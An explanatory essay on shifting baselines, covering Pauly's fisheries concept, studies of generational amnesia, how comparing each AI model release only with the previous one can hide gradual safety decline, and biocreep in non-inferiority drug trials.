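# Shifting baselines: how gradual decline goes unnoticed when the point of comparison moves

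## What a shifting baseline is

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves with the thing it measures, so each observer takes a recent, already altered state as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the idea in 1995 in "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". The paper is one page long, and Pauly said in Mission Blue's interview *Shifting Baselines* that it is one of his most cited.

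Pauly, a fisheries scientist, argued that each generation in his field took as its baseline the fish stocks it found at the start of its career. It measured later change from there and didn't count earlier losses. Stocks had fallen further by the time the next generation started work, and that generation took the lower level as its baseline.

Suppose a bay holds 100 tonnes of cod in 1950 and loses 2 per cent of its stock every year. A scientist who starts work in 1950 and retires in 1975 sees the stock fall to about 60 tonnes. Her successor starts at 60 and retires in 2000 with 36. A third scientist starts at 36 and leaves in 2025, when the bay holds 22. Each scientist measures correctly and reports a loss of about 40 per cent over a career. The bay has lost 78 per cent of its cod since 1950, but someone would find that total only by combining the three records (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 leaves about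 0.22 of the original stock).

The choice of starting point also affects policy. Some fisheries laws require managers to rebuild a stock to its level of, say, 20 years earlier, when fishing had already depleted it. In the invented bay, such a law passed in 2000 would set the target at the 1980 level, about 55 tonnes. Managers could meet that target and still have little more than half of the original stock.

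Pauly's remedy was to treat historical anecdotes, such as old accounts of what people used to catch, as data. He has kept to this view, arguing in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation* that anyone who wants to fight the loss of knowledge about the past has to rely on past information, which many fisheries scientists dismiss as anecdotal. They dismiss it because stories about former abundance can be badly wrong, and a manager who trusts a wrong one will make bad decisions. Most modern stock assessments also account for earlier fishing, either by including historical catches or by estimating how far a stock had already fallen when good data began. This is a fair objection to using anecdotes as evidence, but less of an objection to Pauly's diagnosis, since estimating the early state of a stock is itself a way of restoring the old baseline.

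Some accounts trace the idea further back, to the landscape architect Ian McHarg's 1969 book *Design With Nature*, though the link looks thin. According to Turner, in *Landscape architecture, Ian McHarg and green environmental ethics*, McHarg's chapter "On Values" contrasts the American landscape before people came with the same land under the American Indians and then under European settlers, whose religious beliefs he blames for the damage. McHarg was therefore using a very old baseline, which is what Pauly wanted more scientists to do. But Turner's summary doesn't mention observers whose sense of what is normal changes, which is the part Pauly added.

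A baseline can also shift for the better. In the 1960s, people smoked in enclosed public places everywhere, and young people now find it hard to understand how anyone put up with it.

### Forgetting, and two neighbouring ideas

Generational amnesia occurs when young people never knew the earlier state. The psychological version of the idea puts the starting point earlier in life than Pauly did. Kahn (2026), in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, describes each generation as building its idea of a normal natural world from the environment of its childhood. Personal amnesia occurs when people lived through the change but have forgotten what they once knew, like an old fisherman who remembers the catches of his youth as much the same as today's. Both leave a community with a baseline that is too recent. Telling them apart requires data on what people of different ages remember, which is one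 reason researchers have interviewed fishers.

This distinction affects how to correct the baseline. Young people who never saw the fuller bay can ask older people about it. But if the older people have forgotten it too, asking them makes things worse, because their confident answers confirm the wrong baseline. In that case, only a record from the time will help.

In creeping normality, people accept a large change because each step is too small to object to. The American scientist Jared Diamond used the idea to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree. A baseline can shift even when the change is sudden. If the cod in the bay had collapsed in a single winter in 1974, everyone working that year would have noticed, but the scientist who started in 1975 would still have left the loss out of her count.

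Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people coming to accept known departures from a rule or an expected performance. She studied NASA before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan stresses in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and about the foam debris that later destroyed the shuttle Columbia.

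In practice the two can overlap. Vaughan also describes how each finding that the damage was safe to fly with went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment, so NASA's standard was moving as well. But the remedies differ, because Pauly's young scientist lacks a fact about the past, while NASA's engineers had the facts and needed a reason, or the authority, to hold the latest flight to the original standard.

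### The terms

A baseline, or reference point, is the state or standard against which someone judges a current state. The first scientist's baseline for the bay is the 100 tonnes of 1950. A shifting baseline is one that is replaced by more recent states, so that the comparison no longer includes earlier change. Drift is change in one direction that builds up over many small steps, like the cod's decline of 2 per cent a year.

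A moving reference is a comparison point that changes with each version. A software company uses one when it tests every release against the previous release. A fixed anchor is a comparison point that stays the same across versions. The company would use one if it kept a working copy of its first release and tested every later release against that copy.

In an absolute judgment, a person decides whether one thing is good enough by checking it against a remembered or written standard, as when a teacher passes an essay because it meets the marking scheme. In a relative judgment, a person sees two things together and decides which is better, as when the teacher compares two essays side by side and picks one.

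Both absolute and relative judgments can have either a fixed or a moving reference point. A reviewer who compares this year's model with a stored copy of the first one is making a relative judgment against a fixed reference point. A teacher who marks from memory, without a marking scheme, is making an absolute judgment, but her idea of a pass may shift from year to year without her noticing.

### Model versions in place of fish

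AI developers release their models in series, often building each version on top of the last. Before each release, a judge scores how the new version behaves. The judge may be a human reviewer or an automated evaluator (software that is often itself an AI model). Whoever decides whether to release the new version may naturally ask whether it is worse than the last one. If it is no worse, or only slightly worse, the developer releases it and compares the next version against it.

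The result of such a test is a difference between two scores:

D = J(M) − J(R)

M is the new model, R is the reference, and J is the judge, so J(M) is the judge's score for the new model. Any of the three can change from one release to the next.

The system, M, is meant to change, and the test measures that change. If the judge and the reference both stay the same, any change in D beyond random variation comes from M.

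The judge, J, moves when a reviewer grows used to a certain kind of answer, or when a team rewrites its test questions or switches to a newer automated evaluator. What this does to the result depends on the kind of judgment. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient and gives every answer one extra point. In a relative judgment the new model and the reference both gain the point, and it cancels out of D. In an absolute judgment, where the model has to reach a set score, nothing cancels it, and a model that would have failed last year can pass. (Real leniency is seldom so even. A judge that has grown fond of the style of recent models will favour the newer of the two, and some of the error then survives in D.)

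The reference, R, moves whenever the developer switches to a newer comparison model. If R is always the previous version, D can stay close to zero while the models get steadily worse, for the same reason that no scientist in the bay ever reported a loss of 78 per cent.

All three moved between two model cards that Google published in the summer of 2026. A model card is a short report in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, gives its automated safety scores only as percentage-point differences from the previous model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, reports its scores the same way, but relative to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

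| Automated evaluation | 3.6 Flash against 3.5 Flash (July) | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety (lower is better) | −1.35 | +1.17 |
| Safety across languages (lower is better) | −5.45 | −0.48 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | 0 | no change |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | −3.31 | −0.47 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.25 | +0.84 |

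In August, three of the five measures got worse, one improved and one did not change. Google DeepMind writes that the new model "performs similarly" to the old one, which is a reasonable description of a single step. The changes are small, and the company expects some variation in these automated scores. Its staff also reviewed the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

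Tone got worse in both months and unjustified refusals rose in both, so it would be useful to know the total change since 3.5 Flash. If the same test had scored 3.6 Flash both times, adding the two columns would give that total, because 3.6 Flash's score would cancel out. But Google DeepMind notes in each card that it has refined its automated evaluations and updated the test questions, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The sum for tone is 3.78 points worse, but nobody outside the company can say what that number means. None of this is evidence that the Gemini models are becoming less safe, and the cards do not give a reader enough information to tell whether they are.

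Even the baseline model is a little uncertain. The August table compares 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash, but a footnote gives Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison for tone, probably a leftover from an older card. Google DeepMind also refers readers to earlier cards for the written policies behind the scores. The 3.7 card points to the 3.6 card, the 3.6 card to the 3.5 card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* to the card for Gemini 3 Flash.

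The point of comparison for AI models also changes quickly, whereas the scientists Pauly described kept the same baseline for a whole career. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, three weeks after 3.7 Flash, and Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026) counted it as the third Flash model in six weeks.

The same two cards contain steadier points of comparison. For child safety, Google DeepMind checked both models against launch thresholds set by its expert teams, which are an absolute standard. For part of their work, its red teams, specialists who try to provoke bad behaviour, compared both models with one older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the baseline did not move between the two releases.

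There are also the company's critical capability levels, written descriptions of abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. A level of this kind calls for an absolute judgment, but the evidence for it can still be relative. In July Google DeepMind concluded that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical level chiefly because it was not materially more capable, in the relevant areas, than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached one. (Rules based on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to a chosen baseline, build this kind of comparison into the standard itself.)

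In August the company assessed 3.7 Flash directly against the levels. The model stayed below all of them but reached the alert threshold, an early-warning line, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the older model was below that threshold in February. The rise may well be real, but the August assessment used a version of the company's safety framework dated April 2026, so the threshold may have changed between the two assessments.

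## Evidence that observers forget earlier states

Ten years after Pauly named the shifting baseline, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) wrote that the idea was widely accepted but nobody had tested it quantitatively. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best ever day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had once been common or that sites near the shore had once been productive, even though people still living remembered both.

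The young fishers' ignorance of the past bears most directly on Pauly's idea. The other results would partly be expected even if fishers had good memories. An old fisher has watched the sea for longer and so has more losses to report. A fisher's best ever catch also tends to grow with the number of days fished, even if fish aren't declining, because someone who has fished for 40 years has had four times as many chances of an exceptional day as someone who has fished for ten. Luck probably wouldn't produce a 25-fold gap, so the grouper catches are decent evidence that the fish declined, but weaker evidence about what young fishers consider normal.

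Asking everyone about the same period removes part of the problem. In interviews for *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a greater relative decline since 1970 than younger ones did. A case from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil comes closer to what Pauly described. In *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73 per cent of the older fishers who worked with beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners mistakenly attributed its rarity in the region to natural causes.

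### Photographs and vanished animals

Old photographs can sometimes show how big the fish really were, which interviews can't. From 1956 to 1985, a professional photographer in Key West, Florida, photographed the largest fish that passengers on day-trip boats had caught, which hung on a display board at the dock. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) measured 865 fish in these pictures against the board, whose height had not changed. In 2007 she photographed another 410 trophy fish from the same two boat companies. The average length had fallen from 91.7 centimetres to 42.4, and the average estimated weight from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3.

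Small species had replaced large ones among the trophies, but most kinds of fish had not themselves become smaller (sharks were the main exception). One group of large groupers made up 66 per cent of the trophy weight in the late 1950s, and by 2007 nearly three quarters of the trophies were snappers. Fishing bans explain some of this change, because regulators banned catching goliath grouper in 1990 and Nassau grouper in 1997. But McClenachan still found a significant decline when she excluded the protected species.

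Adjusted for inflation, the price of a day's fishing stayed between 40 and 48 dollars throughout the half-century, and from 1982 to 2006 neither the number of trips nor the average number of passengers changed significantly. McClenachan takes this as a sign that the anglers' baseline had shifted. She may be right, but she didn't interview them, and the price could have stayed steady for other reasons. People may have been paying for a day at sea and the chance of catching something, knowing that their grandparents caught bigger fish. The photographs are much better evidence of the decline than anyone's recollections, but they don't show whether the anglers knew about it.

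They also start late. Commercial fishing had already reduced the sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, and fishers had sold large groupers since at least the 1880s, so the reef of the 1950s was itself depleted. (Which past state ought to serve as the baseline is a separate dispute.)

Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities*, interviewed fishers along the middle and lower Yangtze about two animals that had disappeared altogether, the baiji (a freshwater dolphin) and the Yangtze paddlefish (one of the world's largest freshwater fish). According to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010), they spoke to 599 people aged 22 to 90 and prompted them with photographs, local names and descriptions. Of those interviewed, 89.7 per cent had heard of the baiji and 66.2 per cent of the paddlefish.

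The people who had never heard of the paddlefish were mostly young. More than 70 per cent of people under 40 did not know of it, though it had been an important catch until the 1980s. Turvey told Mongabay that old fishermen would explain how to catch a paddlefish or what a baiji tasted like, while a fisherman of 30 or 40 sitting a couple of metres away had no idea what the animals were. The baiji may have stayed better known because it featured in myths and attracted conservation campaigns, so people could know of it without seeing one.

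The animals had almost certainly gone. The last photographic record of a baiji dates from 2002, and an expedition in 2006 found none. Mongabay (2020) reported that researchers have since concluded that the paddlefish is extinct too.

Turvey and colleagues found that people of all ages were strongly aware that the river's resources were running down, but younger fishers didn't know what specifically it had lost, including the earlier abundance of two commercial fish, Reeves' shad and the Yangtze pufferfish. Someone can therefore be sure that conditions are getting worse and still have little idea how far they have fallen. Turvey attributes the gap to older people not talking to younger ones about species that used to live in the area. This makes it a case of generational amnesia, and the old fishermen's own memories seem to have been intact.

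### What would count as proof

Older and younger people may give different answers because the young are unaware of a real decline, or because the old exaggerate one, since extraordinary catches are easier to remember than ordinary ones. In "Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation" (2009), Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for telling these explanations apart. Independent data must show that the environment changed, and people's perceptions must differ by age or experience in the way the theory predicts.

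Their case study of what villagers knew about local birds met both conditions. But one of the researchers warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

The Key West study clearly meets the first condition but doesn't address the second. The Yangtze study meets both conditions well. Surveys confirmed the losses, and people who came of age as the populations collapsed knew less about the two animals.

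A more recent study from Cabo Verde, an island country off West Africa, shows how hard the first condition is to meet where records are poor. Researchers interviewed fish workers about the past five decades and found evidence of a major decline in catches and in the maximum size of key species. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) reports that young fishers and fishmongers did not fully realise the scale of the loss. But the country's historical catch record is incomplete, so the researchers had to rely on older people's memories to estimate the decline. If the older people exaggerate, the decline was smaller than it appears and the young are less mistaken than they seem. Reports of decline from the West African mainland make it unlikely that faulty memory accounts for all of the apparent loss, but they can't show how much was lost.

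Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used large online questionnaires to ask the public about long-term changes in ten bird species in Britain. They found that the baseline for abundance appeared to shift with each generation. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) adds that a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

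To look for practical consequences, Jones and colleagues also asked participants in the same survey how important it was to conserve the three most threatened species on their list, the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit. For the sparrow and the pipit, older people were more likely to have an accurate sense of the decline and more likely to support conservation. The researchers conclude that generational amnesia reduces support. That is plausible, but older people may care more about sparrows for other reasons, and it is hard to separate these explanations with a survey of this kind.

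### How common the effect is

Jones and colleagues also remarked that there was little empirical evidence for the idea, despite the attention it had received. An earlier review, *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* (2013), covered 84 articles on how communities use plants. Of these, 54 per cent contained some evidence of the syndrome, but it was usually anecdotal, such as a remark that certain plants had become scarce. Another 37 per cent contained no evidence, generally because the researchers hadn't considered whether the plants were declining or whether generations differed. In 7 per cent, the generations shared the same knowledge. Most of the articles had not set out to test the idea, so the review mainly shows how easily passing comments can be counted as evidence for it.

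Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, carried out the first systematic review of shifting baselines across environmental problems in general. They found 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people perceived the environment or changes in it. They sorted the measures by which age group, older or younger, had the higher baseline, meaning that the group expected better conditions or had noticed more deterioration.

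| Subject | Measures | Older people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Older people had the higher baseline in 55 (86 per cent) of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if age made no difference. Including the unclear results lowers the share to 71 per cent overall and 57 per cent for climate change.

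This is good evidence that the age gap is common, but it gives little idea of how wide the gap usually is. The studies were too different to average, so Soga and Gaston counted each measure equally, regardless of sample size, the size of the difference or its statistical significance. The gaps that researchers did measure varied enormously. In one Italian study, the youngest generation of fishers named over 80 per cent fewer bottom-living species as depleted than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference between age groups.

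The share of natural resource studies that found an age gap, 22 out of 23, seems a little too high. Most of these studies concern fisheries, where researchers often set out to find such a gap, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some who found none did not publish. The individual studies are also fairly weak. They averaged 2.0 out of 5 on a standard quality scale, and only half considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the difference.

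It would also be hard to show that most of these studies meet Papworth's first condition, since they gave no detailed information about what the environment had been like. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories had much influence, because nearly all the studies took place where conditions really were deteriorating. That is a fair answer to the concern that older people imagined the decline, but they may still have overstated it.

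A harder problem is that every study in the review compared people of different ages at a single time. Nobody had followed a population for decades to see whether its baseline fell. People may simply report more change as they get older, in which case in 40 years today's young fishers will give much the same answers as today's old ones. Only repeated surveys could rule this out.

Pauly's original claim was about scientists, but about 80 per cent of the measures in the review come from people such as fishers and farmers. The closest test of his claim among professionals did not support it. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. They asked how many birds of each of six species there were now, how many there had been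 at most, and how many there should be. Experience had no significant effect on any of the answers.

The sample was only 44 people, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice. One likely reason for the lack of an effect is that people who monitor birds can consult past counts, so a newcomer can learn about 1970 without having been there. If so, the result fits Pauly's diagnosis quite well. It would mean that a profession with good records of the past depends less on its members' memories, and it would be risky to expect the same of a profession without such records.

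### A sense of normal that lasts a few years

The evidence so far concerns differences between generations or over long careers. Weather lets researchers look for a much faster shift, because people comment on it all the time and thermometers provide an independent record. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. They treated the number of posts about weather as a measure of how remarkable people found it.

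The researchers compared the temperature in each county and each week of the year with the local average for 1981 to 1990. Some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, and more in some seasons than in others, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same unusual temperature where it was new and where it had occurred for years. They allowed for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users and each region's usual seasonal pattern.

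In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold at first produced extra talk about the weather. In counties that had experienced the same cold for more than five years in a row, the extra talk had gone. Unusual heat in humid places became unremarkable even faster, though the estimate was less precise. From the cold weeks Moore and colleagues worked out a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal:

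B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

B is the baseline for a given week, and T₂ is the temperature in that week two years earlier, and so on back to T₈. The weights, w, add up to 1 and reflect how strongly each past year dampened the current reaction. Weather from two to four years earlier had the most influence.

A baseline like this lags a few years behind the climate. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C every year. If the seven weights were equal, the baseline would be five years old on average, and every year would seem 0.25°C warmer than normal, however long the warming continued. After 50 years the town would be 2.5°C warmer than at the start. When the researchers applied their own weights to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions, 26 per cent of the years this century were cooler than people would expect.

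People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures without minding them any less. To check whether people had adapted, with better heating or warmer clothes, Moore and colleagues used software to score the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat still made the mood more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on them.

Posts are an imperfect measure of memory, though. Someone may not bother to post about a fifth freezing January but still remember that Januaries used to be milder. The posts cover less than three years, so the researchers were comparing places with different histories rather than following the same people as their expectations changed. The hot-weather result also became weaker and much less certain when they included dry places. The findings may not apply to floods or wildfires, which are harder to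 get used to. But five years is too short for one generation to replace another, so if the result is right, adults who lived through the earlier weather must have changed what they considered worth mentioning.

A gradual trend can be hard to appreciate even when the whole record is on one page. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, noticed that residents who could point to no dramatic local disasters still felt the loss of skating on the town's lake, which had stopped freezing over. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, makes slow warming easier to see.

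Researchers showed people either a graph of winter temperatures in an invented town or a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. They matched the two sets of data so that the trend over time was equally strong in both, and asked people to rate how much climate change had affected the town. Across the main experiments, with 799 people, those who saw the lake graph gave ratings 0.40 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone from the lake group would give a higher rating than someone from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time.

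*Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that people who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more, and that the results held when the researchers used real data. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 398 people whether the pattern suddenly shifted at any point. Viewers of the lake record were more likely to see a shift, and agreed more closely on the year. The underlying trend was gradual, so the researchers call the sudden shift an illusion. It probably arises because long runs of frozen winters give way to long runs of open water, which tempts viewers to draw a line between them.

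Because the groups saw equally strong trends in different forms, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the age surveys. However, the participants had the town's history in front of them, so the experiment tested how they read graphs rather than what they remembered. There is no correct answer to how badly an invented town has suffered, so the experiment can't establish whether the lake record corrected an underestimate or produced an overestimate. A yes-or-no record can also miss gradual warming, because a lake that freezes every winter will keep counting as frozen until winters become too mild for it to freeze.

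## Why comparing each version with the last one misses slow decline

The town that warmed by 0.05°C a year never seemed more than 0.25°C warmer than normal to the people living there. A developer who compares each release with a recent one has the same problem, but because the developer chose the rule that moves the baseline, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how much decline the rule can hide.

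Suppose a model's safety score falls by d points with every version. The developer compares each new version with the one released k versions earlier, and stops the release if the score has dropped by more than m points, the alarm margin. Leaving random error aside, the drop is always

gap = kd

Suppose a system's score falls by d points per version, and an alarm is triggered when the score is at least m points lower than it was k versions earlier. The measured drop is always kd, so if kd is smaller than m, the alarm is never triggered, however long the decline continues. Comparing with the previous version (k = 1) misses any decline slower than m points per version. Comparing with an older version lowers that limit to m/k points per version, but still misses slower declines.

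If each version scores d points lower than the last and the developer compares every version with the first, the gap after n updates is nd, which passes a margin of m after about m/d updates. With a loss of 0.4 points per version and a margin of 1 point, the gap from the first version reaches 1.2 points at the third update and triggers the alarm, while the gap from the previous version stays at 0.4 and never does. A decline half as fast would still trigger the alarm, after about twice as many updates.

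A rule that compares each version only with the previous one allows any series of losses, equal or not, as long as each is below the margin. Ten versions could therefore lose almost 10 points in total.

### Using an average as the baseline

Some baselines move only part of the way towards each new state. Suppose the developer keeps a running average of past scores and, after each release, moves it a fraction a of the way to the latest score. Let G be the gap between this baseline and a new version's score. The update closes a fraction a of the gap, and the next version then widens it by d:

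next G = (1 − a)G + d

The gap stops growing when the amount closed, aG, equals the amount added, d. It therefore settles at

G = d/a

When a = 1, the baseline moves to the latest version each time and the gap is d, as in the previous-version rule. When a is close to 0, the baseline hardly moves, and for a long time the gap grows by nearly d with each version, as with a fixed anchor. The warming town fits a = 0.2, since 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

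With the same loss of 0.4 points per version, a baseline with a = 0.5 settles 0.8 points above the current model, so a margin of 1 point never triggers an alarm. With a = 0.2, the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18 and approaches 2, so the alarm comes at the fourth update. But if the decline then stopped with the gap at 2 points, the baseline would keep falling towards the model's score. Four versions later, the gap would be below 1 point again and the alarm would stop, even though the model's score had not improved.

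Quality engineers use the same kind of average safely because they use it to smooth the recent results and then compare it with a fixed target, instead of using it as the baseline. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes this method, called the exponentially weighted moving average chart.

### An example with random error

Real test scores vary by chance, which can hide a decline or create the appearance of one. Suppose a model refuses 98.0 per cent of harmful requests, and the rate falls by 0.4 percentage points with each of the next ten versions. Before each release, the developer runs 20,000 test prompts on the new version and another 20,000 on the reference version, and stops the release if the new version scores more than 1 point lower.

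The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the difference between two scores, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N]

where p₁ and p₂ are the true refusal rates and N is the number of prompts run on each model. For the original and the third update, with rates of 98.0 and 96.8 per cent, it comes to 0.16 points. The true gap of 1.2 points is 0.2 above the margin, or about 1.3 standard errors, so the check has a 90 per cent chance of triggering an alarm.

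When the developer compares neighbouring versions, the true gap is 0.6 points below the margin. At the first update, that is about four standard errors, so an alarm is extremely unlikely. Random error grows as refusals become less consistent, but the chance of an alarm at the tenth update is still only 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one alarm across all ten checks is about 2 per cent. After the tenth update, the model refuses 94.0 per cent of harmful requests, and its failures have tripled from two in every hundred to six.

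A smaller test set changes both checks:

| Prompts run on each model | Chance that previous-version checks trigger any alarm in ten updates | Chance that the first-version check triggers an alarm at the third update | Chance of a false alarm in ten updates if the model never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 5,000 | 47% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 61% | 43% |

The previous-version check triggers more alarms when the test is less precise, because random error sometimes makes a true drop of 0.4 points look like more than 1. With 1,000 prompts, an alarm is almost certain at some point, but it is weak evidence of decline because a model that hasn't changed has a 43 per cent chance of triggering one. With 5,000 prompts, false alarms are rare, so an alarm is good evidence that something is wrong. Even then, a developer who repeated the test would see a drop of less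 than 1 point at least nine times in ten, and might well attribute the first result to chance.

A small test set also makes the comparison with the first version less likely to detect a decline, but the chance of detection rises as the gap widens. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of an alarm is 61 per cent at the third update, 90 per cent at the fifth and over 99.9 per cent at the tenth. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a gap ten times as wide takes roughly a hundredth as many prompts.

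The developer could instead tighten the margin. With 20,000 prompts and a margin of 0.25 points, each previous-version check would catch the 0.4-point drop about three times in four or better. But over ten updates an unchanged model would have a 31 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a decline of 0.1 points per version would still usually pass. (Running the same prompts on both models would reduce the error, since two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. It would help both kinds of check.)

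### Biocreep in drug trials

Medicine has had this problem for decades. When an effective drug exists, it is often unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the current one. A cheaper or safer drug may be worth having even if it works slightly less well. A non-inferiority trial therefore tests whether any loss of effectiveness is smaller than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

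If a slightly worse drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, and this keeps happening, the current treatment may eventually be no better than a placebo. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) call this biocreep in *Non-inferiority trials*. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (2020) explains that the same problem could arise with lengths of treatment if researchers test ever shorter courses, each against the last one accepted. It proposes testing all the lengths in one trial instead.

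A drug trial is stricter than the alarm rule in the example. The developer stops a release only after seeing a large enough drop, whereas a drug company must show that a large drop is unlikely. Usually the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss must lie below the margin. A drug that is worse by exactly the margin therefore has only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and a chain in which every new drug loses the full margin is a worst case.

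If the drug rule were applied to the invented model, with 20,000 prompts and the same 1-point margin, comparisons with the previous version would now have about a 79 per cent chance of blocking at least one of the ten releases. With 1,000 prompts, the rule would block an unchanged model 64 per cent of the time, so the developer would have a strong reason to run a bigger test. But with 100,000 prompts, all ten releases would almost certainly pass, because the rule permits losses below 1 point and the developer could show convincingly that each loss was that small.

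The size of the margin depends partly on money, because a smaller margin requires a larger trial. D'Agostino and colleagues give the example of infection drugs with a 70 per cent success rate, where a trial with a margin of 15 points needs about 400 patients. A margin of 10 points needs about 900, which may be impossible for a rare infection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to allow a margin of 10 points when cure rates were above 90 per cent, 15 points when they were between 80 and 90, and 20 points when they were lower, so the permitted loss grew as the drugs got worse. The FDA dropped this scheme and became stricter, partly out of concern about biocreep.

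D'Agostino and colleagues think the problem is easy to solve, because regulators can insist that new drugs are always compared with the best one available. This is sensible, but someone has to know which drug is best, and the one with the highest measured effect often owes part of that result to chance. The same is true of models. If ten versions each had a true refusal rate of 98 per cent and took a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score would on average be about 0.7 points too high. A developer who used that score as the reference without retesting the model would see declines that hadn't happened.

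### When biocreep is rare

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials to find out how often biocreep occurs. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. Patients on the placebo suffered the outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug (a hazard ratio of 1.5). In each of the next ten trials, a new drug had to be shown to keep at least half of the current standard's benefit. They ran each set of conditions 1,000 times and counted the chains in which an ineffective drug, with a hazard ratio of 1.10 or less, or a harmful one, with a ratio below 1, was approved.

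Biocreep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial and the researchers analysed the results properly. In many settings, no chain led to the approval of an ineffective drug. In the worst setting, where new drugs were on average much weaker than the first and each trial stopped after 100 outcomes, 6.0 per cent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug and 1.0 per cent to the approval of a harmful one. With 500 outcomes per trial, those figures fell to 1.0 and 0.1 per cent. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the standard treatment tended to alternate between getting better and getting worse rather than steadily decline.

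Two features of the design help explain this. First, a new drug became the standard only if its estimated effect was larger than the current standard's, which is close to the remedy D'Agostino and colleagues recommended. In a separate test, though, choosing the comparator that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass hardly changed the results. Second, each analysis estimated the new drug's effect against a placebo by adding up the results along the chain, and allowed for the uncertainty in those results. The test therefore still depended on the original placebo trial, even though every trial compared a drug with a recent one. The simulation is reassuring about chains with these protections but provides little evidence about chains without them.

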